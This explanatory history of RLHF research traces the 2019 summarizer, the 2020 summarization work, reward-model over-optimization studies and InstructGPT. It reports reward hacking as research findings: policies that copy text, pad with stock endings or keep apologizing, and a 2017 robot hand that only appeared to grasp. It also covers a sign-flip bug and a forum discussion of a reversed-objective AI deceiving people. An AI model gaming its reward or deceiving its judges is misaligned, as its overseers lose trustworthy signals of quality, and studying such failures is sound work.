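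How a training program applies the penalty can matter too. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared four versions on mathematics problems in *A Comedy of Estimators*. Subtracting the logarithm from the reward, as Ziegler's team had done, gave stable training and the best results. A popular alternative, which puts a different estimate of the distance directly into the loss, was stable but did worse, and the other two versions were unstable or collapsed. A program checked the answers in these experiments, so they don't show which version works best with human feedback.

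### Cheerful and descriptive stories

For the story tasks, the researchers first trained GPT-2 further on a large collection of books. The model then continued excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens by about a sentence. Labelers picked the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" one in the other. For the first task, the researchers instructed them to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative.

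In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. The untuned model has someone ask whether he can help them. The model trained for cheerfulness has the constable smile, obviously pleased to see them.

Ziegler and colleagues compared models on 1,024 excerpts and decided each one by a majority of three labelers. The table shows how often the model trained on 5,000 human choices won:

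| Opponent | Cheerful | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 88% | 86% |
| Model tuned to please the Amazon review classifier | 77% | Not tested |
| Model trained on 20,000 human choices | 48% | 47% |
| Model trained on 5,000 choices collected throughout training | 50% | 48% |

Training on 5,000 human choices worked as well as training on 20,000, and for cheerfulness even 2,500 worked well. GPT-2 had probably learned to recognize cheerful sentences during pretraining, so fine-tuning only had to teach it that people preferred them.

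The comparison with the review classifier shows why human judgments were worth paying for. The classifier was a reasonable measure of positive writing, but the model tuned to it tended to write text that sounded like a favorable review. One of its continuations of a tense scene between two characters begins "I love this. I love this whole room." Labelers read the text as a story and preferred a continuation with a smile between the characters.

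These percentages come from the same pool of labelers who trained the models. Ziegler and colleagues called this "perilous", because a high score shows that a model has learned what its labelers choose, but not that their choices reflect what the researchers wanted. This hardly mattered for the story tasks, since most people can recognize a cheerful sentence, but it mattered much more for summaries.

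Other programmers have since reproduced the training on the story tasks. The ICLR blog post *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reports learning curves nearly identical to those from OpenAI's released code. Some of OpenAI's original data had been lost or corrupted, so the programmers used similar datasets instead. They also found that small details mattered. For example, in an informal test, omitting a step that rescales the model's outputs made the policy drift from the starting model faster and perform worse.

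### Summaries that beat the human ones

To write a summary, the model read up to 500 tokens of a Reddit post or news article, followed by "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read"), and then wrote up to 75 tokens. The people who wrote the Reddit posts had included short summaries, and the news articles, from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, came with published highlights.

The main models trained on 60,000 human choices, 12 times as many as the story models. They didn't use the human-written summaries at all. By the labelers' votes on 1,024 texts from each source, they did very well against almost everything:

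| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

In the last row, labelers preferred a copy of the text's first three sentences to the trained model's summary. Copying takes no understanding, which suggests that the model, which had only recently learned to write coherent paragraphs, seemed much better than people for some reason other than skill at summarizing.

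The trained model was in fact copying too. On Reddit posts, 71 percent of its sentences came word for word from the post, and on news articles 98 percent did. Nobody had built a copying mechanism into it. The researchers counted the copied sentences in each kind of summary, and judged for themselves whether the models' summaries were accurate, using 30 texts from each source:

| | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate summaries, Reddit | Accurate summaries, news |
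|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on human choices | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Trained to imitate human summaries | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Trained on both | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human-written summaries | 1% | 3% | Not counted | Not counted |

The models that paraphrased were often inaccurate. In one Reddit post, a musician was jealous of the singer Emma Blackery's ability and had no idea why her songs were so moving. The model trained to imitate human summaries wrote that the musician was jealous of the music and had no clue why. The copying model skipped the post's first lines and copied the next few sentences almost word for word. Its summary was accurate but left out the jealousy.

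The model was somewhat selective about what it copied. It began its summaries of news articles with the article's first three words 78 percent of the time, but only 1.4 percent of the time when the article opened with a short label and a colon, such as "Fully charged:". When summarizing Reddit posts, it almost never copied an opening like "hi" or "okay". Ziegler and colleagues called the models "smart copiers" for this reason. But untuned GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so the human choices may have taught the model nothing about summarizing except to copy.

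### Why did it learn to copy?

One explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The labelers' instructions told them to reject false statements but didn't mention copying. Untuned GPT-2 sometimes copied sentences, and those sentences were accurate. Labelers chose those samples, and training made copying more common.

This explains why the copying model beat other models that made things up, but not why labelers also preferred copied sentences to the human-written summaries, which the researchers found accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Labelers preferred the first three sentences of the text to the human summary 97 percent of the time on Reddit and 89 percent on news.

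The researchers' other explanation was that labelers had found a shortcut. Reading an article and comparing four summaries takes time, but a glance is enough to see whether a sentence comes from the article. A labeler who picks the summary that copies the most can work quickly and rarely chooses a false one.

Labelers were sometimes right to reject the human summaries, though. The musician's own summary of the post about Blackery was "Emma music gud yes very love magic". Jokes like this make the Reddit figure less damning, and both explanations are probably partly right. The news summaries are a better test because professional journalists wrote them, and labelers still preferred the model's summaries 84 percent of the time.

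ROUGE, a common automatic measure of word overlap with the human-written summary, ranked the models differently from the labelers. It placed imitation above training on human choices alone and scored the combination of the two highest, yet labelers preferred the pure copier to the combination on 80 percent of Reddit posts and 74 percent of news articles. Neither ranking shows which model was best, because ROUGE can't detect false statements and many of the labelers apparently checked for little else.

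The summarizer, like the 2017 robot hand that only appeared to grasp, earned its reward by producing what people chose. In the summarizer's case, the problem came from how the labelers did their job, so collecting more labels from the same people would not have fixed it. The reward model and the policy had both learned well from the labels, and Ziegler and colleagues concluded that label quality was the main limit on their results.

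### How often people agreed

The labelers worked for Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data. The researchers gave Scale written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. Scale taught the task to a few trusted workers and used the comparisons they agreed on as test questions. It mixed these into the work of a larger group of freelancers and removed those who did badly on them.

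Afterward, two of the researchers labeled a sample of 100 comparisons for each of two tasks and measured how often people picked the same text out of four:

| | Cheerful stories | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |

Even the researchers, who had designed the tasks and were trying to answer carefully, disagreed with each other nearly 40 percent of the time. Some disagreement is natural when the samples are similar. But researchers and labelers agreed much less often, and on summaries their agreement was only 13 percentage points better than chance.

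On summaries, labelers also agreed more with each other than with the researchers, which would happen if many labelers followed a rule that the researchers didn't. This is weak evidence for the copying shortcut, because the margins of error are several points wide and the samples came from untuned GPT-2, which rarely copied.

Bad work was hard to detect because a labeler whose answer differed from the researchers' might have been careless or might have honestly seen the text differently. The test questions also became less useful as training went on. They contained samples from untuned GPT-2, so once the policy's writing had changed, an attentive worker could tell them from the real questions.

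An earlier version of the task asked labelers to rate each text from 1 to 10. Good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their standards drifted as the model's writing changed. Because many texts received a 7 or an 8, workers could pass the quality checks without much effort. Asking people to pick the best sample avoided these problems, although they still disagreed.

### The sign-flip bug

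During one run to train a model to write cheerful stories, the researchers went to sleep and woke to find it writing only sexually explicit text, however innocent the story's opening. Someone had accidentally reversed a sign while reorganizing the code.

The effect depends on exactly which signs changed. There are three cases to compare:

| Version | What the policy maximizes | Result |
|---|---|---|
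| Intended | r − β log(π / ρ) | Cheerful, fluent text |
| Whole objective reversed | −r + β log(π / ρ) | Gibberish |
| The actual bug | −r − β log(π / ρ) | The worst text, written fluently |

The bug reversed the sign of the whole objective and also the sign of the KL penalty within it. The two reversals canceled out for the penalty, so it still kept the text close to natural language, but the score stayed reversed. If the bug had reversed only the whole objective, the penalty would have become a reward for moving away from GPT-2, and the policy would have drifted into nonsense, which is usually harmless.

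In the earlier example, the two texts would now score 0 and −2 instead of 0 and 2. With β at 1, the better text's share would fall from its original 10 percent to about 1.5 percent. Over a training run, the policy moved toward whatever labelers liked least. Because the instructions told labelers to give explicit text very low ratings, the policy learned to write explicit text.

The labelers could presumably see that something was wrong, but they had no way to stop the run. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving them one, modeled on the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to halt the assembly line.

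Participants in the online discussion *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* considered whether a similar bug could make a much more powerful AI system pursue the opposite of what people want. One replied that developers would notice and switch the system off, as OpenAI had. He added that an untrained system with a reversed objective usually fails to learn anything, and that it would need time to learn how to deceive anyone. He put the chance that such a system would kill everyone before people noticed at less than one in a million.

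His estimate was for a system that starts out knowing nothing. GPT-2 could already write fluently before reward training began, which is why it produced fluent text despite the bug instead of failing. He accepted that such a bug seemed possible if developers gave a literal goal to a system that already knew a lot about the world, but he doubted that AI would develop that way. The incident is better evidence that ordinary coding errors can train a capable model toward the wrong goal than that such errors would go unnoticed. The researchers caught this one, though only after training had finished.

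### Labels before training or throughout it

Offline labels had worked badly for the 2017 agents, so Ziegler and colleagues expected to need fresh labels throughout training and built a system to collect them online. It sent the current policy's samples to Scale, typically received labels in about 30 minutes, and retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. Training paused if too few labels had arrived. The system requested labels faster early in training, so that three-quarters of the additional labels were due by the halfway point.

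The story tasks didn't need the system, since labels collected offline, on samples from the starting model alone, worked just as well. A short continuation doesn't change much as it becomes more cheerful, and the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from the samples people have judged. The 2017 agents had no such penalty, which may be one reason they went wrong more easily.

Online labels helped with summaries. Labelers preferred the model trained on them to the offline model on 64 percent of Reddit posts and 65 percent of news articles, and the offline model often wrote inaccurate summaries. An untuned GPT-2 rarely writes a good summary, so offline labels mostly compare bad ones. But the advantage is uncertain, because human labels were too expensive for the researchers to repeat each run. On Reddit, labelers preferred the model trained on 60,000 choices to the one trained on 30,000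 in only 40 percent of comparisons.

Online collection also had serious drawbacks. Label collection, reward model training and policy training all had to run at the same time, so a bug in any one of them stopped everything. To debug, the researchers often had to switch to offline training, fix one part on its own and then switch back.

The worst problem was checking the labels. With a 30-minute deadline, Scale had little time to catch poor work, and by the time it identified a careless labeler, some of that person's answers had already gone into training the reward model. The team often didn't learn that quality had fallen until a run was over, which is probably why the copying shortcut went unnoticed. Even the offline experiments used the same hurried process, because the researchers had assumed they would need online labels.

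They decided to collect labels in batches in future:

1. Collect a large batch of choices between samples from the starting model, and take the time to check them.
2. Train the reward model on the batch, then freeze it.
3. Train the policy on the frozen reward model.
4. Collect a new batch from the improved policy, retrain the reward model on all the labels so far, and repeat.

A frozen reward model is risky, as the Atari experiments of 2018 had shown. But each new batch of labels lets people see what the policy has learned and rate bad behavior lower. Batches also let the researchers work on one part of the system at a time. The team used batches in its next summarization project, in 2020, and worked much more closely with its labelers.

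### Asking an easier question

Better checking would not have removed all the disagreement, because even careful people find summaries hard to compare. One summary may leave out the main point, another may repeat itself, and a third may get a name wrong. Two people can agree on these faults and still choose differently because they disagree about which matters most. Averaging over more labelers reduces random errors, but it doesn't identify which labelers are careless.

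Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it. If one labeler objects to a wrong name and another to a missing point, each can look at the other's answer and agree that the fault is real. This makes a labeler who reports a nonexistent fault much easier to identify than one who prefers a different summary.

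## Better labels and over-optimized summaries, 2020

In September 2020 OpenAI's Reflection team published a second attempt at summarization, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The 2019 models had learned to copy sentences because labelers rewarded copying, so the team put a lot of effort into getting better labels. People preferred the new models' summaries of Reddit posts to those the posters had written. The team also measured how far it could optimize a policy against a reward model before the summaries got worse.

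### Closer work with the labelers

The new project differed from the old one in several ways at once:

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| When labels arrived | During training, usually within 30 minutes | In large batches, between training runs |
| Labelers | Freelancers managed by Scale AI | Contractors in direct contact with the researchers |
| The labeler's task | Pick the best of four summaries | Pick the better of two |
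| Model size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion |
| Starting model | Usually GPT-2 itself | A GPT-3-style model that had first learned to imitate human summaries |

According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a post about the project, the team hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so they could not earn more by rushing. During paid training, new labelers saw which summaries the researchers had picked and why. Later they could ask questions in a shared chat room, and some discussed disagreements with the researchers on video calls. The team dismissed the labelers who performed worst.

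Labelers read the two summaries before they saw the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how sure they were that one summary was better. The first reward model trained on about 10,800 comparisons and the last on 64,832, which took thousands of hours to label.

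On a sample of pairs, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Labelers were now about as close to the researchers as the researchers were to one another, though the 2019 figures aren't directly comparable because they involved four choices instead of two.

Much of the remaining disagreement probably came from hard choices between summaries. In one post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 worries that she will cry while shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. She is also struggling to organize her bridesmaids. One summary covered both problems but wrongly described her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and causing offense. Labelers chose the first summary by four votes to three.

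### Better than the human summaries

The policy and the reward model both started from the imitation model, and the KL penalty now measured the policy's distance from it. The reward model learned from pairs, using the same formula as in 2017. PPO then trained the policy on a million summaries.

An imitation model with about 12 billion parameters beat the human-written summary 43 percent of the time. A model about a tenth of that size, trained on human feedback, won 61 percent of the time, and a 6.7-billion-parameter version won 70 percent. Part of the advantage of training on feedback came from length. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write up to the limit of 48 tokens. After OpenAI corrected for length, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's figure fell to 65 percent.

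Labelers also rated 45 percent of the larger model's summaries 7 out of 7 for overall quality, compared with 23 percent of the human-written ones. Many Reddit users summarize their own posts carelessly, so this doesn't mean the model had reached human level.

The wholesale copying of 2019 had largely gone. In the larger model's summaries, 46 percent of the two-word sequences also appeared in the post, compared with 49 percent for an imitation model of the same size. The smaller model copied slightly more than its imitation counterpart, 53 percent against 49.

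### News articles

The team trained only on Reddit posts this time, then tested the models on news articles. Labelers rated the summaries from 1 to 7:

| Summary | Average score | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation model trained on Reddit | 4.41 | 127 |
| Human-feedback model trained on Reddit | 5.25 | 175 |
| Imitation model trained on news | 5.40 | 300 |
| The published highlights | 5.54 | 314 |
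| The article's first three sentences | 6.23 | 475 |

All three models had 6.7 billion parameters. The human-feedback model came close to the one trained on news, with summaries little more than half as long. It had apparently learned something about summarizing that wasn't specific to Reddit.

The last row helps to explain why labelers in 2019 preferred an article's first three sentences to its published highlights. The better-trained labelers of 2020 shared this preference, which had looked like carelessness in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues reread the 20 cases out of 143 in which it was strongest. In 13, the highlights left out a key point, often because the news site had written them for readers who had already seen the headline. In 10, the highlights included facts that weren't in the article. Correcting for length also lowered the score of the first three sentences to 5.68. The 2019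 labelers were therefore probably right about the highlights more often than it had seemed.

### Pushing a reward model too far

The new reward model was sensitive to who did what to whom. When the researchers swapped the people's roles in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97 percent of the time. However, when a labeler improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76 percent of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63 percent of the time.

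A policy can exploit such errors. Over-optimization means training a policy so hard against a reward model that its real quality falls while its predicted quality keeps rising. The team tested for it like this:

1. They froze an earlier reward model with 1.3 billion parameters.
2. They trained a series of policies against it, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last.
3. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.
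4. The researchers compared the labelers' verdicts with the reward model's predictions.

With a fairly strong penalty, the summaries improved. As the penalty weakened, the reward model predicted further improvement, but labelers liked the summaries less and less. Eventually the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries that people considered worse.

Policies trained on this reward model ended at KL distances of 3.8, 9.4 and 19 from the starting model when β, the strength of the penalty, was 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 respectively. The most extreme policy reached 250. For a 48-token summary, a distance of 19 is about as far per token as the cheerful story model of 2019 had moved. At 250, the policy typically gave each token it wrote about 180 times the probability that the starting model did.

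One post came from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to take up gymnastics. The extreme policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ends "want change this dumbass shitty ass policy pls". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a secretive girlfriend have nearly the same structure and a similar ending. They still convey roughly what each post was about.

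The endings may have come from a sensible rule. About two-thirds of the posts were about relationships, and many asked for advice, so a request for help often belongs in the summary. But the final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model had learned the rule too broadly. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, about two times out of three it preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added to the end.

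The team could correct such errors because it collected labels in batches. The final reward model's training data included about 8,300 comparisons between summaries from two of the policies trained on the earlier reward model.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring the curve of true quality in detail was expensive because every point required new human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labeled 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, optimized against a proxy, and used the gold model's score as the measure of true quality.

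They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers to the same prompt and a program keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Best-of-n changes nothing inside the model, but a larger n still puts more pressure on the reward model. Its KL distance from ordinary sampling has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

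If d is the square root of the KL distance, these formulas fit the average gain in gold score, R:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are numbers fitted separately for each method, and β is no longer the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, α measures how much optimization helps at first, and β measures how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain.

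Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n (these values are invented). With n at 10, the KL distance is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40, and d is 1.18. The gain is 1.18 × (0.8 − 0.2 × 1.18), or 0.67. Larger values of n give:

| n | KL distance | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, which is 2 in this example and corresponds to about 147 answers. Choosing from more answers than that makes the result worse on average. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

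Results for single questions are less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than "A sponge" but a much lower gold score.

Random noise alone in the proxy can't explain the fall. If half the variation in its scores is noise, an answer that scores 2 points above average is about 1 point better. Choosing the top answer still improves quality, but by less than the scores increase. For quality to fall, the proxy has to go wrong on unusual text. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length when extra words no longer help.

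Larger proxies were less prone to over-optimization. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. A policy five times larger did not over-optimize more, although the researchers tested only two sizes. They warned that their formulas may fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model. They treated the gold model as the truth, so the study leaves out cases like the 2017 robot hand, which fooled the people judging it.

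### More labels and more rounds

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the number of labels affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. They found that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance the policy may travel. Moving further from the starting model stops helping once K passes roughly log M. Labels also bring sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises √log M by only about 40 percent.

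They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. The slow growth is more certain than the exact formula, since plain log M fitted almost as well for their smallest proxies. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, but they did not test a policy trained by reinforcement learning or use human labels.

Another remedy is to collect fresh labels on the current policy's output, which the 2020 team had relied on. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this with a gold model. Over-optimization shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Combining several reward models also reduces over-optimization but doesn't eliminate it, according to earlier work cited in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

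Optimizing against an imperfect reward model doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true score, which does no harm because the model still ranks every answer correctly. Quality can also fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the errors favor something the policy can easily produce. In a case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, and the policy kept apologizing until training collapsed.

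### Did the labels or the reinforcement learning do the work?

Soon after the 2020 paper came out, a critic in an online discussion argued that it combined two nearly unrelated ideas. The first was to collect careful comparisons and fit a reward model to them. The second was to train the policy on that reward model by reinforcement learning, which is expensive and hard to get working. The critic doubted that reinforcement learning was necessary and suggested that labelers could instead mark the bad words, such as "Canada" in "Paris, the capital of Canada", and training could make those words less likely. Other readers credited the improvement since 2019 mainly to better labels and larger models.

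Marking words would work for false statements but not for omissions. For example, the summary that mentioned only the bride's fear of crying has no wrong word to mark.

Good evidence supports the rest of the criticism. The 2019 team had already used PPO with a KL penalty, and its models learned to copy. Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-n with their own reward models. When the two methods reached the same average reward, people judged the summaries about equally good, so quality seems to have depended more on the reward model than on the optimization method.

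A later experiment used no reinforcement learning. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), researchers used 100 pieces of written human feedback to improve a model's summaries, then trained a model to imitate the improved versions. Its summaries beat human ones 51 percent of the time, give or take 5 points. A model trained to imitate the unimproved summaries did so 44 percent of the time.

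Reinforcement learning still has a practical advantage, because a trained policy writes only one summary for each one it delivers, while best-of-64 writes 64. But the policy has to be trained first, and training OpenAI's larger one took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n.

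Stiennon and colleagues left out the most useful comparison, which was with a model trained to imitate excellent summaries that people had spent the same thousands of hours writing. They considered it too expensive. The critic also pointed out that the people who judged the final summaries had supplied the training labels, which gave an advantage to the model trained on their preferences. This problem was less serious than in 2019, because labelers agreed with researchers on 73 percent of the final comparisons, as often as they agreed with one another.

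Better labels and larger models therefore probably explain most of the improvement over 2019, although the team changed too much at once to separate their effects. Over-optimization also affects best-of-n, so dropping reinforcement learning would not have removed the risk. Some newer methods train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimize too, and that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning describes their results well.

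## From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

The summarization models of 2020 were trained for a single task, but OpenAI's customers wanted to use GPT-3 for many. GPT-3 often failed to follow their instructions because it had learned only to continue text from the internet. In one example, a prompt in French asked for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, wrote a story about the frog.

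On January 27, 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, the interface through which outside programmers use its models. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), this was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product. That March, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explained how OpenAI had trained InstructGPT. Christiano, Leike and Schulman were among the 20 researchers who wrote the paper.

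### Demonstrations, rankings and PPO

The training had three stages:

1. Labelers wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them from about 13,000 examples.
2. Models wrote four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Labelers ranked the answers, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences.
3. PPO trained the imitation model on about 31,000 prompts to write answers that the reward model scored highly, with a KL penalty for moving away from the imitation model. This stage used no new human labels.

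Ranking several answers at once is a quick way to collect comparisons. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. For each pair, the reward model's loss is:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the labeler preferred, y_l is the other answer, and σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. The formula is the 2017 comparison formula in shorter notation.

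When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because the same answer appeared in several pairs. They solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example. This also saved computation, since the reward model had to process each answer only once.

OpenAI trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters but used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them, because a 175-billion-parameter reward model required much more compute and its training was sometimes unstable.

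The models that customers used in early 2022 differed slightly from the ones in the paper. OpenAI wrote at the time that it had trained them on the same human data by a similar method. It later disclosed that several had been trained without reinforcement learning, only by imitating human demonstrations and model answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7.

### Where the labels and prompts came from

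OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. Some prompts covered controversial subjects, so OpenAI wanted people who could recognize sensitive text. Applicants flagged sensitive passages, ranked answers and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. OpenAI looked for roughly 75 percent agreement with its researchers on the flags and rankings, and an average grade of 6 out of 7 for the replies.

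Customers rarely sent instructions to ordinary GPT-3, so labelers wrote the first prompts. OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT on demonstrations alone and offered it in the Playground, a web page for trying out models. Most of the later prompts came from Playground users, who saw a notice that OpenAI might train on what they typed. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from each user and tested the models only on prompts from users whose text was not in the training data.

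About 46 percent of these prompts asked the model to generate text, such as a story. Another 12 percent were open questions, 11 percent asked for ideas and 8 percent were chat. Only 4 percent asked for a summary. More than 96 percent of the dataset was in English.

Contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues cared more about the latter two, but training for them would have meant deciding which requests the model should refuse, and the team left that for later. InstructGPT therefore usually did what a user asked even if the result could be harmful.

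### How much it improved

Labelers preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. GPT-3 did better when its prompt included examples of instructions and good answers, but labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71 percent of the time.

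Most of the test prompts came from people already using an InstructGPT model, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. So the researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results were similar.

The largest InstructGPT also beat the imitation model of the same size about 73 percent of the time, so the rankings and PPO added a good deal to what the model had learned from demonstrations. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of PPO from that of human judgments on 33,000 more prompts.

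The evidence on truthfulness is positive but weaker than OpenAI first reported. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, such as summaries, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. In the first version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues claimed that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In the conference version, they wrote only "more often" and thanked two outside researchers for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains. The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size.

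InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request, the two were about equally toxic. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, because it had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. These tests use pairs of sentences and score a model as unbiased if it gives both sentences in a pair the same probability. When InstructGPT was told to be respectful, its probabilities became more uneven, which the tests score as more bias.

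Some of InstructGPT's faults probably came from the labels. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed several possibilities. The researchers had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and they suspected that the reward model had learned to favor hedging in general. InstructGPT also accepted false premises, offering several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

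### The loss on standard tests

Training on customers' prompts made the models worse at some other tasks. Their scores fell on two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, and on translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability from training a model to follow people's wishes. They worried that developers would avoid a method with a high tax and use less aligned models.

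Their remedy was to mix some of GPT-3's original training text into the PPO stage. The policy then maximized the average of:

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] + γ log π(z)

The part before γ is the 2019 objective, with ρ now standing for the imitation model. The new term, log π(z), increases with the probability the policy gives to z, a passage from the original training text. γ sets how much weight this term gets.

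With this addition, scores improved on all the affected tests and passed GPT-3's on HellaSwag, but they remained below GPT-3's on SQuAD, DROP and translation. Labelers liked the answers about as much as before. A stronger KL penalty worked less well. It lowered the reward and never fully restored the scores on the reading tests. This may be because the penalty applies only to answers the policy writes to customers' prompts, and few of those prompts resemble a reading test.

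Imitation and PPO together took less than 2 percent as much computing as GPT-3's original training. OpenAI described the process as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out with prompts.

### Aligned to whom?

Ouyang and colleagues didn't claim to have aligned the model with human values in general. They listed several groups whose preferences had shaped it:

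- The labelers wrote the demonstrations and rankings. They were mostly English speakers from the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American.
- The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases.
- OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. What they wanted could differ from what their own users wanted, for example if a company hoped to keep people on its site for as long as possible.
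- OpenAI's employees were the first people on the waiting list for the API, so the early customers came disproportionately from their networks.

The labelers also disagreed in about 27 percent of comparisons. To save money, the researchers usually had only one person label each comparison, so they couldn't tell which prompts people disagreed about. They pointed out that the average preference may be the wrong target, because when a text mainly affects a minority group, that group's opinion should perhaps count for more.

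The researchers checked whether the model had learned only the preferences of its own 40 contractors. A separate group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the contractors did. Reward models also predicted the choices of labelers they hadn't been trained on with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for labelers they had been trained on. But the new labelers came from the same two companies, so these results are little evidence of how people with very different values would judge the model.

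Ouyang and colleagues thought it impossible to train one system that suits everyone. They suggested building models that different groups could adjust to their own values, but acknowledged that one group's model may still affect everyone else.

### What ChatGPT added

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free research preview. OpenAI (2022) described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained by the same methods with slightly different data. OpenAI fine-tuned it from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which followed GPT-3.

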